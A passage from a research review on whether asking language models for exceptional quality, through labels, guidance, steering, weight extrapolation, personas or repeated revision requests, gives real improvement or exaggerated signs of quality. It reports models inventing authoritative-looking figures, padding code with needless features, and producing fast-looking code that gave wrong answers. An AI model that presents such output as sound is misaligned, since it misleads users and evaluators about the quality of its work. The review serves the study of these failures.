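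This is real improvement on a held-out measure. One likely reason is that each round gave the model examples of the level it had to reach next, so it never had to extrapolate far. Lu and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from GPT-2's original predictions.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the marker with a list of scored attributes, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They started with human ratings of chatbot answers on seven attributes, converted to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A model trained on these ratings then labelled more conversations. For the main tests, they requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else.

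With GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained on one set of conversations without labels earned 80% of ChatGPT 3.5's total score. Adding the human ratings as labels raised this to 96%, and further changes raised it to 104%. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers to 80 prompts also placed SteerLM first, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did and with overlapping error ranges.

SteerLM's answers were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. This doesn't show that the high label caused the length, because the comparison is between two different models. Testing that would require comparing answers from the same model at quality 5, 7 and 9, which Dong and colleagues don't report. They also didn't try a quality label above 9.

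The experiments did vary two other labels, toxicity and humour. Raising the toxicity label from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 moved measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, so each step added less than the one before. For humour, the model was asked for a good way to spend a day. At settings from 0 to 3 it gave a long list of activities, and at 6 it added a cheeky remark at the end. At 9, it produced the line "By spending it with you, of course!" On this one prompt, the top setting exaggerated the humour at the expense of usefulness, even though 9 was an ordinary label in training.

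Later versions of SteerLM use a scale from 0 to 4, as described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024). A user could still type "helpfulness:9", but the published work on these versions doesn't test what would happen. Even values on the scale control the answers only loosely. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM training doesn't explicitly make answers match the requested attributes, and adds a training stage to bring them closer. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity.

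### Labels at the edge of the data

*Rewards-in-Context*, by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), comes closest to using an out-of-range quality label. They scored chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, converted each score to standard deviations from the average, and wrote it into the prompt to one decimal place. A user can set such a number as high as they like, which isn't possible with a marker.

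Yang and colleagues set the top of each scale at the highest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, which is about 4. If the real scores were normally distributed, roughly one answer in 30,000 would reach that level. The real scores may have had a shorter upper tail, and 4 would then lie beyond all the training data. Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers scored that high.

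Answers with the maximum score on two qualities at once are rarer still, but the model is asked for one when a user gives both qualities equal weight. If the scores were independent, one answer in a billion would qualify. Helpfulness and harmlessness tend to conflict, so answers that maximize both are even rarer. The researchers therefore added a second stage of training for this pair. They requested near-maximum combinations, scored the model's answers, and trained it on the better ones with their actual scores as labels.

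Requesting higher scores generally produced higher scores. According to the scorers, the model also achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained by reinforcement learning. But the same scorers supplied both the labels and the test results, and no human judges took part.

The sample answers are less impressive. In one, a user complained that the pranks suggested so far had nothing to do with pens. With both labels at the maximum, the model apologised twice, wrote twice that it was trying to help, wished the user a good day and suggested no pranks. This reads like a caricature of a polite assistant, though the other two samples at the same setting were ordinary. With harmlessness at the maximum and helpfulness at the minimum, the model mostly replied that it didn't understand the question. Because the model was also told to be unhelpful, these replies aren't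 clear evidence of exaggerated harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues found a different problem when they used pairs of scores that tend to rise together, such as those from two similar reward models with a correlation of 0.6. The model no longer showed a clear trade-off between the scores, perhaps because it had learned to follow one label and ignore the other. Separate labels for different aspects of good writing would presumably have the same problem, since they also tend to rise together.

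### Labels in recent pretraining

Since 2025, studies that add labels to a model's initial training data have mostly aimed at faster learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each document's web address before its text, which cut the required training by up to a third. Prompting the finished model with a suitable address also improved its results on standard tests and reduced harmful output. An address can work as a rough quality label because a model can learn what sort of writing to expect from an encyclopedia or a gossip site.

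*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also tests scores for educational value, from 0 to 5, as labels. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), finely graded quality scores placed before each document sped up training, while coarse scores made no noticeable difference. Models trained with the finely graded scores needed only 60 billion tokens (word fragments) to match the results of standard training on 100 billion.

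These experiments measure what a model has learned, but not how its writing changes when someone raises the quality label. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with labels for content type, language, subject area and source. It lists no quality label, so a user has none to set too high.

### Guidance for text

Classifier-free guidance needs no special training in a language model, because the model can already predict the next token with or without the prompt. Suppose the next word can only be "Wow" or "The". "Wow" has a probability of 20% with a prompt asking for an enthusiastic reply and 2% without it. A guidance strength of 1.5 raises the probability of "Wow" to 47%, and a strength of 3 raises it to 97%.

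Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested this on a range of tasks. On programming problems, unit tests decide whether the answer is right, so no scorer is involved. These are the results for a model with 350 million parameters:

| Guidance strength | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 11.0% | 22.0% |
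| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

The gain at 1.1 is about one problem out of 164, so the later decline is better supported. The right-hand column falls from the start because guidance makes the attempts more alike. With guidance, the model could no longer solve some hard problems that it had occasionally solved without it.

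Results on other tests were mixed even at a single moderate strength of 1.5. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 74% to 81% at completing passages but fell from 56% to 53% on trivia questions.

On arithmetic word problems, weak guidance made models more accurate and more likely to finish with an answer in the required format. Strong guidance kept the format but lowered the accuracy. The output still looked like a worked solution with an answer at the end. That is closer to caricature than to incoherence, although Sanchez and colleagues didn't measure whether any feature was exaggerated.

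They also tested style by instructing a chatbot to write, for example, a sad or an enthusiastic response. Guidance amplified the difference between these instructions and the default ones. In blind comparisons, the benefit peaked at a strength of 3, where people thought the guided answer followed the style instruction better 75% of the time. The answers stayed relevant to the user's question up to that strength but became less relevant from 4 upwards. At 5, a reply about a data-privacy scandal began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

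The useful strengths are therefore much lower than the 7.5 common in image generation. However, all these tests amplified a task or a tone rather than a request for quality, so they show what happens when a model follows a prompt too closely.

### Adding a trait to the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes on its way to the next token. In a common version, researchers record this internal state for answers that show a trait, such as honesty, and for answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector v that roughly represents the trait. While the model writes, they add a multiple of v to its state h:

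h′ = h + α · v.

The coefficient α is the strength setting. Its values can't be compared between studies, because the vectors differ in length and researchers add them at different layers.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports results for steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on many traits and personas. As the coefficient rose, the trait grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, almost to zero. At high coefficients the output broke down rather than becoming a caricature, which would have kept the trait.

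Coherence can fall steeply as steering gets stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from a 27-billion-parameter model counted as coherent at a steering coefficient of 1, but only 20% did at 3 and only four answers did at 5. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence collapses sooner when steering pushes a model towards an extreme persona than when it pushes towards neutral behaviour.

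Other studies found a useful range of steering strengths below the point of collapse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model to ask particular kinds of question. Agreement with the target rose with the steering coefficient for all seven kinds and passed 0.9 out of 1 for four of them. Fluency usually stayed high at first, then fell at large coefficients. Steering also worked better than a plain instruction for most kinds of question.

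The clearest case of an exaggerated trait comes from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which describes steering a Gemma model along a single internal feature. Without steering, 6% of the model's answers to questions about itself used "we". At a coefficient of −200, all of them did, and the text remained coherent. At −400, all of them still used "we", but the text had become very repetitive, with the number of different words falling from about two thirds of all words to a quarter. The result at −400 is therefore partly an exaggerated trait and partly a breakdown in the writing.

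Repetition is probably so common because, in the formula, a large α makes the added vector much larger than the original state, which carries the information about the question and the sentence so far. Most language models also rescale the state before using it in later layers, so when α is very large, the state they use points in almost the same direction at every position. The model then tends to produce the same words at each step.

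The effect on length is different here than under the other methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on steering a 27-billion-parameter model towards honesty and compassion. Adding the same vector everywhere made the text less natural at high coefficients but didn't make answers longer.

None of these studies built a vector for quality, which is broader than honesty, a persona or a habit of writing "we". A vector built from the difference between good and bad essays would probably contain markers like length, vocabulary and layout along with whatever makes the good essays good. Steering with it might exaggerate those markers before the text became incoherent.

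### Extrapolating the weights

The strongest case for real improvement comes from a method that changes the model itself. Chatbot developers usually train a model first on example answers and then on people's or AI judges' preferences between answers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, took the model's weights before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and continued in the same direction:

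θ₂ = θ₁ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀).

ExPO moves a model further from its starting point without more training. At α = 0.3, the new model lies 30% further from that point than preference training had taken it. The method's rationale is that preference training often stops before it reaches the best point, partly because developers deliberately keep the model close to where it began.

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to 12 publicly available models, choosing α between 0.1 and 0.5 with a reward model not used to train them. They had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of a reference model. Extrapolation raised the win rate of all 12 models, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also provides a win rate corrected for length. That rate also rose for all 12, but by an average of 2.1 points, about half as much. For one model, the correction reduced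 the gain from 10.1 points to 2.4.

Even so, the remaining gain counts against the claim that going beyond the training data only exaggerates signs of quality. Average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics also rose slightly overall, so any change in style did not come with an overall loss of ability.

To find out when the method works best, the team trained versions of one model on different shares of the same preference data and extrapolated from each.

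| Preference data used | Win rate, before → after | Length-corrected win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 → 11.5 | 9.1 → 14.7 |
| 10% | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

The version trained on 20% of the data beat the fully trained one after extrapolation, so more data did not reliably give a better direction. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% had learned a shortcut, because preferred answers in the data were a little longer than rejected ones (319 tokens against 277). Even a very small α made this model's answers much longer, without a sustained rise in the reward model's score. The best scores usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, and making answers longer than that did not help.

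This result is caricature because length increases while measured quality stalls. The same method improved other versions of the same model, so the result doesn't depend on extrapolation alone. Extrapolation amplifies whatever preference training changed, whether that is better content or more words. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate also made the later extrapolation worse, probably because the model had learned to rely more on length as a shortcut.

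The direction also has to come from training that improved the model. Extrapolating from a raw language model past one trained on example answers lowered the reward score. Combining models with different origins could make the output collapse.

### The missing test of a higher label

In several of these experiments, text that exaggerated the signs of quality would have counted as a success if it scored well. Korbak et al. and Yang et al. each used the same scorers to label training data and to measure final results. Dong et al. and Zheng et al. relied heavily on GPT-4 for evaluation, though Dong et al. also ran a small human study of SteerLM. The human votes in *Quark* and the unit tests in the guidance study are better evidence, but they concern fluency and programming, where ornate prose would not show up.

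The steering studies mostly use a model to judge whether the text shows the trait and whether it is coherent, so an overwritten but grammatical essay could pass both checks. Automatic checks can also miss outright damage. The repetition detector in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* flagged only 14% of the answers at −400, and *Steering at the Source* reports that a standard test of instruction-following failed to detect the early stages of breakdown. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) searches for the largest coefficient at which a grader model still rates the text coherent, and repeats the search with three graders to test how much the choice of grader matters.

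None of these studies sets a quality label known to be above its training range and measures the result. Researchers could do this by training a model only on answers rated 0 to 6, asking it for a 9, and comparing its answers with real answers rated 9. *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control* (2021) takes this general approach to length, sentiment and the amount of rewording in a paraphrase, testing values that the models had not seen in training. Doing the same with quality would show whether the model's answers resemble real 9s or are just longer and more ornate versions of answers rated 6.

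## Prompts that ask language models for exceptional writing, answers or code

Most people who use a language model can ask for quality only in words, not by raising a quality label or steering coefficient. They often do this by describing the model as an expert, a prize-winning novelist or a genius. Cleo Nardo argued in 2023 that such praise backfires when it is too extravagant.

### The character with an IQ of 9000

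Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, compared two prompts. One introduces Alice, a smart and honest assistant with an encyclopaedia to hand, and then has another character ask her a question. The other introduces Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power and perfect honesty. Nardo expected a model to answer less accurately as Jane than as Alice, for these reasons:

1. A language model continues a prompt with whatever would be likely to follow it on the internet.
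2. Praising a character therefore improves the answers only if characters praised in that way tend to answer correctly.
3. Characters described as smart and honest do answer correctly more often than others, so modest praise helps.
4. A truthful writer would not give anyone an IQ of 9000, so a text that does is probably fiction.
5. Fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes, because bad writers assert a character's intelligence without showing it and let the character blunder when the plot needs it.

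To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without any praise, people who really are smart get 90% right, and fictional geniuses get 50%. If a fifth of the texts that call a character "smart" are fiction, the model playing Alice should get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% right. If 99% of the texts that mention an IQ of 9000 are fiction, the model playing Jane should get about 50%.

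Nardo added that Jane would be more likely than Alice to invent gadgets, but less likely to give a correct blueprint for one. Jane's answers would exaggerate the outward signs of intelligence while being right less often. This would happen because the model had correctly learned what kinds of text extravagant descriptions come from, not because of Goodhart's law, since no one has selected texts by a measure of intelligence. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned in the same way about text that only an AI could have written.

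According to Nardo, beginning a prompt by insisting that everything in it is true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the text, and many fictional narrators swear they are telling the truth.

### Which premises hold for a trained assistant

The argument treats GPT-4 as a model of internet text, which describes a language model before its developers train it as an assistant. If that training succeeds, the model will likely give the right answer no matter who is supposed to be speaking, so the argument's first premise fails for the kinds of question the training covers.

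An assistant can presumably recognise that an IQ of 9000 is absurd, so the premise about fiction probably holds, but recognising the absurdity need not change the answer. A person told to play a genius with an IQ of 9000 would still name Paris as the capital of France.

A direct test would give the same questions to a model before and after its training as an assistant, while raising the IQ of the character in the prompt from 100 to 150 and then to 9000. If Nardo's argument is right, the earlier model's accuracy should rise and then fall. The assistant's accuracy should hardly change if the later training worked. No one seems to have published this test. The existing experiments use assistants and mostly believable descriptions, so they mainly test the premise that modest praise helps.

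### Expert personas on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas on nine open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The personas were 112 occupations and 50 social roles, such as mother or friend. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics. No persona significantly improved accuracy compared with using none. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. For two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of the personas had a significant effect.

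Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy. But when Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best persona in advance, they often did no better than choosing at random. With 162 personas answering a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck, so the gain is little evidence that the personas added expertise.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to raising a request step by step. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, using personas with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up added 0.7 percentage points to accuracy on average, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top, although the graduate persona did not fit the expected order. The study also made the personas more specialised, for example from an expert in history to one in ancient history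 to one in Minoan civilisation, and each step added 0.8 points.

Part of the education effect may come from models answering worse when told they are uneducated, rather than better when told they have a degree. Irrelevant details given to the model, such as a name or a favourite colour, could matter far more than expertise and sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points.

Researchers have tested extravagant incentives more directly than extravagant praise. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered models a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Other prompts threatened to punch the model or kick a puppy if it was wrong. Five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times per prompt. On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons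 with the plain prompt showed a statistically significant difference, all in two Gemini models. Meincke and colleagues concluded that neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference overall.

Promising a model a trillion-dollar tip is about as implausible as telling it that it has an IQ of 9000. If absurd claims led assistants to make the mistakes of fictional characters, the tip should have lowered accuracy, but it didn't. This is only indirect evidence against Nardo's argument, because the tip doesn't describe the character who answers. The science test results also don't establish whether modest praise helps, because even the plain prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

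Two of the stranger prompts did affect scores. One told the model to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and could earn a billion dollars. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points, but Meincke and colleagues regard this as a quirk of one model. The other was an email that threatened to shut the model down. Both Gemini models did worse with it because they often discussed the email instead of answering the question.

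Some studies have found that expert personas reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reported 71.6% accuracy on MMLU without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. One small model solved a simple dice problem without a persona but got it wrong when given a mathematician persona. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This differs from Nardo's explanation, which predicts that believable praise will help.

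Personas can also help for reasons that have little to do with expertise. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that each of ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. The professor persona raised it most, but since every persona helped, most of the gain must have come from something other than academic knowledge. In frontier models, the choice of persona changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

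### Expert personas in open-ended work

A persona can make a longer answer look more expert without making it more accurate, but it can't do this to a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter.

Hu and colleagues tested their long personas on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model marks out of 10. The personas raised marks by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think the science persona raised marks by giving answers a structured format closer to what the judging model scores highly, not by adding knowledge. Longer personas generally brought larger gains in format and tone and larger losses in factual accuracy.

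In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions in medicine, law and other fields. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the answers out of 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
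| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Role matched to the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

Answers in the matched role were deeper but less clear, which the average does not show. They were also substantially longer, with more caveats and technical terms. But Xiao and colleagues had written those role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so the model was partly doing what they had asked. The roles helped most with requests for advice, where caution has some value. The plain prompt did best on requests for an explanation.

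A test with newer models found bigger changes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist. They removed the role from a copy of each request and added the same instructions to both versions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A program checked whether the answers obeyed them, and a model judged the rest. The table shows how much the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

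| Model | Expert depth | Complete and usable result | Obeyed instructions exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

The gains in depth remained when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain them. They also remained when three other models judged the answers, and three human annotators largely agreed with the original judge about depth. In one example, a model asked about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries gave a generic prediction method. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model warned that the usual treatment with fluids could be dangerous for patients with brain injuries. This looks like real improvement, although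 the role came from an ordinary request, not an extreme one.

The loss of exactness was just as robust. Giving models a role reduced their compliance with instructions about an answer's content more than with instructions about its layout. Perhaps the models put the conventions of the role ahead of the user's constraints. A cardiologist's guideline would normally contain commas, for example, so a model in that role might use them even when told not to.

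The roles also slightly increased unsupported specifics in most models. When Ji and colleagues examined 321 such cases from the largest Qwen model, about a third involved statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions. They call this "authoritative specificity". Exact figures and citations suggest expertise, and a model can easily invent them. Nobody checked whether these details were false. The increase disappeared after adjusting for length, so roles probably make answers more elaborate, and elaborate answers contain more unsupported detail. It is unclear whether the answers became more accurate overall, because the result depended on which model judged them.

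### Repeatedly asking for better code

Users can also seek exceptional quality by repeatedly asking a model to improve its work. In late 2023, ChatGPT users made a game of asking for a picture to be "more" of something, such as a more serious Santa Claus, and the scenes tended to end up set in outer space. Woolf (2025), in *write better code*, tried the same approach with programming, where speed and correctness can be measured.

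The task was to take a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, find those whose digits add up to 30, and return the difference between the largest and the smallest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, first wrote a correct program that ran in 657 milliseconds. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times.

| Request | Speed compared with the first program | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
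| 1 | 2.7 times | Reorganised the program around a class and calculated digit sums in advance |
| 2 | 5.1 times, after repairs | Split the work between processes, but crashed as written |
| 3 | 4.1 times | Added more structure and went back to a slower way of summing digits |
| 4 | About 100 times | Compiled the slow part, and added monitoring, shutdown handling and a formatted results table |

The last program ran without bugs in about 6 milliseconds, a hundredfold gain in speed. It also included what the model called "enterprise-level features", which Woolf considered the programming equivalent of the pictures ending up in space. These features, such as monitoring and orderly shutdown, are markers of professional software that a company might want in a large service, but they have no use in a short puzzle. A program can therefore get better while also gaining unnecessary signs of quality,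 and those signs don't make the whole result a caricature.

The speed gains were also uneven. After the third request, Woolf had begun to think the improvement was running out, but the next request brought the largest gain.

In a second series, Woolf defined "fully optimized" in advance to include efficiency and parallel processing and to exclude unnecessary code. Woolf also threatened a $100 fine for falling short, then imposed it with each request for more. The first program was 59 times as fast as the original and much shorter than the elaborate versions. The next three were 9, 65 and 100 times as fast as the original, but all three gave wrong answers.

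The mistake came from a trick that experts use in very fast code. The program read each number four binary digits at a time, which gives its digits in base 16 instead of base 10. The number 30, for example, is 1E in base 16, where E stands for 14, so the program added 1 and 14 to get 15 instead of adding 3 and 0 to get 3. The error was easy to catch. A million draws from 100,000 numbers almost always include both 3,999 and 99,930, so the right answer is nearly always 95,931, while adding base-16 digits gives 99,735.

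Woolf noticed the error and asked the model to fix it. The corrected program was still 95 times as fast as the original. Precise instructions removed the ornament but introduced a subtler fault: the code looked expertly optimised and ran fast, but it solved the wrong problem. In the two-curve test, speed would be the requested score and correctness would be the held-out measure, and only speed would have looked good for three versions in a row.

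Woolf used only one puzzle and one conversation of each kind, and he repaired some of the programs by hand before timing them. The model never ran its own code. A coding agent that tests each revision would probably have caught the crashes, and perhaps the wrong digit sums, but the monitoring would not have caused standard tests to fail.

### Repeated revision of ideas, proofs and stories

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested longer series of revisions in *Another Turn, Better Output?*. Four models answered 50 problems in each of three areas, programming, mathematics and scientific ideas, and then revised each answer 11 times. Some prompts were vague ("Improve it") and others named a goal, such as making an idea more practical.

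In programming, the stronger models did best on their first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4's first attempts passed the tests on 90% of problems in one condition, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth version. Meanwhile, the programs grew longer without changing much in meaning. This looks much worse than Woolf's result, perhaps because Woolf's model had the whole conversation, while these models had only their previous answer and the request to improve it. Without the original task, a model can easily rewrite a program so that it no longer does what the tests require.

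When asked to make ideas more novel, Llama 3.1 8B ended with answers more than 16 times as long as its first ones. Under every prompt, fewer than 9% of the phrases in its last answer were new. This is partly breakdown, since the text had become repetitive, but growing longer without adding new content also fits caricature. Claude's answers grew about fourfold under the same request for novelty, and 84% of the phrases in its final version were new. New phrases don't prove that an idea is better, and the judge model found that ideas revised for novelty became less feasible over time.

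Mathematics gave the opposite result. Averaged over the prompts, Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 41% over the series. It reached about 82% when Javaji and colleagues asked for more detail on each step, compared with about 34% when they asked it to "improve" the solution. These numbers are surprisingly high for a small model on competition problems, particularly one that could no longer see the question. A Gemini model did the grading and may have given credit for thorough explanations, which could explain some of the rise.

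There is less evidence on prose. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which one model writes a story, another criticises and scores it, and the first revises it. The scores rose with every round, but most of the gain came from the first revision. A story could score 100% after two or three rounds, and further revision sometimes seemed to make it worse. The scores came from the same models whose criticism guided the revisions, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

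*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) compares three models that revised documents over ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it added so much text that the meaning drifted and users liked the result less. GPT-4o made more mistakes but changed less and improved the documents more steadily. Adding too much text lowered users' ratings even when the additions were correct.

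Of the prose studies, these come closest to showing that models exaggerate the signs of quality. The longer a model keeps "improving" a document, the more it adds, and readers don't necessarily want the additions. But these studies measure length, repetition and ratings. No study seems to have counted adjectives and stock phrases in successive drafts of an essay while readers rated each draft blind.

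### Measuring caricature in text

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a method that finds the relevant features automatically, whereas counting adjectives requires choosing the features in advance. They were concerned about researchers using language models to simulate people in surveys and online discussions. For example, when they had GPT-4 write a forum post about computers by a nonbinary person, it wrote about identity issues instead.

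They define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. A portrait too distorted to recognise is not a caricature. Likewise, when a model is asked for exceptional quality, its output is a caricature only if the signs of quality it exaggerates are still recognisable. Otherwise, the output has broken down.

The method first checks whether the subject is recognisable by training a classifier to distinguish 100 texts written as a particular persona on a topic from 100 written on the same topic as an unspecified "person". If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no caricature.

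The next step measures exaggeration. GPT-4 writes some texts with the persona but no topic, and others with the topic but no persona. The method finds the words that distinguish these two sets and uses them to build an axis V in a space of text embeddings, running from the topic towards the persona. If A is the average similarity to V of the texts being tested, T that of the texts with only the topic, and P that of the texts with only the persona, then

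exaggeration = (A − T) / (P − T).

The score is 0 if the persona's posts about computers resemble anyone's posts about computers, and 1 if they resemble that persona's posts on no particular topic. For example, if T is −0.2, P is 0.4 and A is 0.1, the score is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas. The classifier could distinguish all of them from the unspecified person, though it distinguished men and women only weakly in the forum posts. Exaggeration was greatest for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and fell as topics became more specific. Text with a low score could still contain stereotypes. For example, posts by a "woman" scored low even though some praised a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier.

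The method could be adapted to quality by replacing the persona with a request for brilliance. For an essay on tides, the reference texts would be ordinary essays on tides and "brilliant" essays on no set subject. A high score would mean that the brilliant essay on tides sounded like a generic brilliant essay and had little to do with tides. Repeating the test with requests for a "good" essay, a "brilliant" essay and "the best essay ever written" would show whether the exaggeration grows as the requests become more extreme.

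The original method would need two changes. It takes the model's own output as its reference for the persona, so the adapted version would measure the model's idea of brilliance. Adding essays that human readers rated highly would show whether that idea matches real excellence. The method also doesn't measure quality. The classifier would distinguish an essay with a clearer argument and better examples from an ordinary one just as easily as it would an exaggerated essay. A high exaggeration score could count as caricature, in the sense used here, only if separate human ratings showed that quality had stopped rising.

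### Which tasks favour which outcome

Asking for expertise usually doesn't improve a model's score on multiple-choice questions, and sometimes lowers it slightly. A grander description of expertise adds no facts, so it can't supply an answer the model lacks. These tests also can't detect exaggerated signs of quality, because they score only the chosen letter. An assistant that added a page of meaningless jargon to every correct answer would get the same score.

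Giving a model a role tends to have mixed effects on professional advice. The role can lead the model to consider complications it would otherwise leave out, but the added detail also brings jargon, invented figures and failures to follow instructions. A role is probably more useful if it adds information about the task, as "cardiologist" does, than if it adds almost none, like "genius".

Requests for better code are more likely to produce real improvement when the user names a measurable goal and checks the result. If the user asks only for something "better", the model adds some decorative features that make the code look professional. A narrow goal such as speed reduces these additions but makes it more important to check that the code is correct.

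Ideas, essays and stories seem to improve at first and then become more elaborate, with weaker models repeating themselves. Caricature also has the most room to develop in these tasks, because the form of an essay doesn't limit how ornate it can become. The findings from *CoMPosT* suggest a remedy writers could test, which is to make the subject more specific rather than the praise more extravagant.

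## Tasks where true quality can be measured exactly

Readers can disagree about whether an essay has improved or only become more ornate, but there is much less room to disagree about how far a simulated robot walked or whether a proof is valid. In tasks like these, the held-out measure of the two-curve test can be the goal itself. Suppose the best robots in the training data have longer legs than the others, and a model asked for a better robot gives it enormous ones. The robot's simulated score goes up only if it walks further. Checking the answers similarly identified Woolf's fast but wrong programs.

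An exact score doesn't show why a design failed, so someone still has to inspect the design to find out. A robot might fall over because its legs are exaggeratedly long, which would be caricature, or because its parts don't work together, which would be breakdown.

### Asking for the best value in the data

In offline design, a model learns from a fixed collection of designs with measured values and proposes new ones without being able to test any along the way. This suits problems where tests are expensive, such as drug discovery. Many methods train a scorer to predict a design's value and then search for designs it rates highly, which risks the Goodhart failures described earlier. Inverse methods instead train a generator on designs labeled with their values, then ask it for a design with a high value.

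In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) built DDOM, an inverse method that uses a diffusion model to generate designs instead of pictures. Training gives extra weight to the better designs, and classifier-free guidance amplifies the label's effect, at a scale of w = 3 in the notation used above. Ideally they would have requested the value of the best possible design, but nobody knows that value in advance, so they requested the highest value in the training data.

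They tried this on six tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection of offline design problems. For each task the model generated 256 designs, and the table gives the value of the best one, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Value requested (best in the data) | Best of 256 designs | Task maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence of 8 letters that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.971 | 1.0 |
| DNA sequence of 10 letters that binds to a protein | 0.005 | 0.885 | 2.128 |
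| Superconductor with a high critical temperature | 74.0 | 103.6 | 185 |
| Body of the "Ant" robot | 165 | 548 | 590 |
| Body of the "D'Kitty" robot | 199 | 251 | 340 |
| Drug with particular chemical properties | 383,700 | 387,950 | 443,000 |

(For the drug task, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues printed the task maximum as the best value in the data. The figure here comes from *Diffusion Models as Constrained Samplers for Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2024) and fits their normalised scores.)

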